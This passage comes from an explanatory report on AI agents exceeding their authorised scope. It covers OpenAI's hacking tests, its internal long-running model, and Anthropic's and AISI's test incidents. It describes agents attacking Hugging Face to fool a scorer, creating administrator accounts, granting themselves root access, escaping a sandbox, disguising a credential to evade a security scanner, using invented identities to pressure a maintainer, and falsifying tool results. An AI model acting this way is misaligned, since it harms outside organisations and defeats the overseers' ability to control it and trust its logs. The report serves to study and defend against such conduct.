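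METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found they could leave one another messages in the package store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters (a group of machines that work as one system) and downloaded four private code repositories.

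These agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Blocked tasks still explain much of the behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. An agent that starts with an honest attempt can therefore end up committing a deliberate breach when the task is impossible and the time limit is long.

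The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. METR suggests they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from other agents rather than an attacker.

Some agents also widened their access in the package store. On 26 June, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential, and agents then created two administrator accounts. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, withdrew the shared credential and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt store. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

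METR's findings have some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

### An agent that gave itself root access

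OpenAI found a simpler case of an agent giving itself access in its training records. OpenAI had asked the agent to publish a post with a particular time on a local test website, but the site had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had *root* privileges, which allow full control of a machine. It used them to edit the file that determines who may act as an administrator, gave itself root access and then changed the time.

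OpenAI mentions no instruction against this, so it looks like an honest attempt to finish a blocked task. But the training process rewarded the result, which makes a model more likely to do it again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. So a model can learn to get around access limits even if nobody meant to teach it that.

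### A long-running model in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case outside a hacking test, involving a model used internally for tasks lasting hours or days. OpenAI told the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, the chat service it uses. But the instructions for the experiment's public benchmark were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

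In another case, the model tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The conflicting instructions partly excuse the GitHub post, but not this second attempt, because the model knew about the block.

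OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones the monitor missed to be minor. In one of these, the model looked for a missing resource by logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it started a second coding session in a mode that skips approvals, although the task didn't require that mode.

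In the second coding session, the agent chose more freedom than it needed. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it monitored or replayed, so these examples don't show how often such behavior occurs.

### Tests that reached real organisations

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, and they mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

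The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a training failure. That view is reasonable for actions based on a false belief, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well.

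AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

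In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. A second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

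### How the agents gained access

The cases involve four routes: changing permissions, using a credential, exploiting a flaw, and using access the agent already had. Several cases involve more than one.

| Incident | Main route | Did the agent change permissions? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered time on a post | Root access that its browser already had | Yes, its own | Blocked task |
| Package store, June | Shared credential and an unknown flaw | Yes, it created administrator accounts | Breach of instructions |
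| Hugging Face, July | Exposed credentials and unknown flaws | It mainly used other identities | Breach of instructions |
| Post on GitHub | Flaw in the sandbox | No | Conflicting instructions |
| Disguised credential | Credential that a scanner had blocked | No | Breach of a known limit |
| Other machines at OpenAI | Access that it already had | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Open internet access, weak passwords and exposed credentials | No | False belief, then in some runs a known breach |
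| Invented identities on GitHub | Open internet access and new accounts | No | Difficult task without a clear limit |

Agents clearly changed permissions in only two of the eight cases. In most of the others, they used indirect routes. The invented identities, for example, were a way to act through a human approver, which no permission check on the agent would have revealed.

### Which cases cloud permissions could have stopped

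The agent with the root browser is the easiest case. It could change permissions unrelated to its task, and a browser without root privileges would have prevented it from granting itself permissions.

Separate identities would have shown which agent wrote each message in the package store, but they would not have prevented the messages. According to METR, agents could write them with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. A cloud platform's ban on agents granting themselves permissions would not have prevented the creation of the new administrator accounts either. The package store manages those accounts itself, and a flaw in the store made it issue a valid administrator credential.

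Cloud permissions could have done more to limit the next step. On 19 July, agents moved from the package store to the machine underneath it and then took control of a cluster. They obtained tokens, including some for OpenAI's cloud identity service, and used them to set up public entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network. A narrower role for the cluster could have limited what those tokens allowed, and an organisation-wide deny rule could have blocked the public entry points. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the agents also changed any cloud permissions. OpenAI has since introduced controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, which applies the idea behind the ban on agents granting themselves permissions to the network.

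Some permission checks did block agents. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential from a Hugging Face machine and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's system denied its requests for the cluster's stored secrets. Other agents got further with stronger credentials. At OpenAI, the long-running model could not enter other employees' machines, but it could enter its own user's machines. An identity limited to its task would have kept it out of those too.

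Cloud permissions would have made little difference in the Anthropic and AISI tests, because the agents attacked outside organisations over the internet. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped all six of Anthropic's runs. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, so a list of approved websites might well have included GitHub.

### What the tests say about ordinary use

These incidents are arguably weak evidence of how an invoice agent would behave. Most come from tests in which a model was told to hack something, often with its usual safeguards switched off. Several also depended on configuration errors or unsolvable tasks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate of such attacks was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software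 that customers get.

The published counts also vary widely:

| Test | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI's overall share is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent that processes invoices.

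These figures also don't measure how often agents use more permission than they need. To measure that, a tester could give agents ordinary tasks and a choice of two roles, one with just enough permission and one with much more, and count how often they chose the second. The tester could then repeat the tasks with one necessary permission missing and count how many agents reported the problem and how many looked for a way around it.

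The sceptic's objection is weaker against cases from everyday work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 from public documents and believes most of those occurred in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent exceeded its scope and tried to hide something. METR chose cases that were interesting or detailed and doesn't know how many ordinary sessions produced them, so the list shows that the behaviour occurs outside tests but not how often.

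Newer models may do better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's evaluation included a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic says only the newest of its three models stopped on its own, but warns against drawing conclusions from so few incidents. How often a customer's agent exceeds its authorised scope will also depend on the tools and permissions the customer gives it.

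### Rare failures among many agents

Even a very low rate matters if a company runs enough agents. The company in the example handles 2,000 invoices a day, or 730,000 a year. At the rate in Anthropic's review, about 31 runs a year would go wrong. That rate comes from hacking tests, so it is not a forecast. If the true rate were 100 times lower, the company could still expect about one such run every three years.

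A short trial can't rule out such attempts. If the company watched 1,000 runs and saw no attempt to gain access, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or six invoices a day. OpenAI said it saw no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access to its long-running model, but this is similarly hard to interpret because the number of sessions is unknown.

These calculations treat each run as independent, but agents can share what they find. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for the others. If 100 copies of the invoice agent share storage, one copy that finds a stronger credential could pass it to the other 99. The company can reduce this risk by limiting what each copy can write to storage that the others read.

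The company should also keep its logs where agents can't change them. METR found falsified tool results, all of them small tests of the technique, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but a platform log such as CloudTrail, which the agent's own software doesn't write, would avoid most of the problem.

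Somebody also has to act on the logs. On 27 June, a day after agents created their first administrator accounts in OpenAI's package store, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop the run. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.
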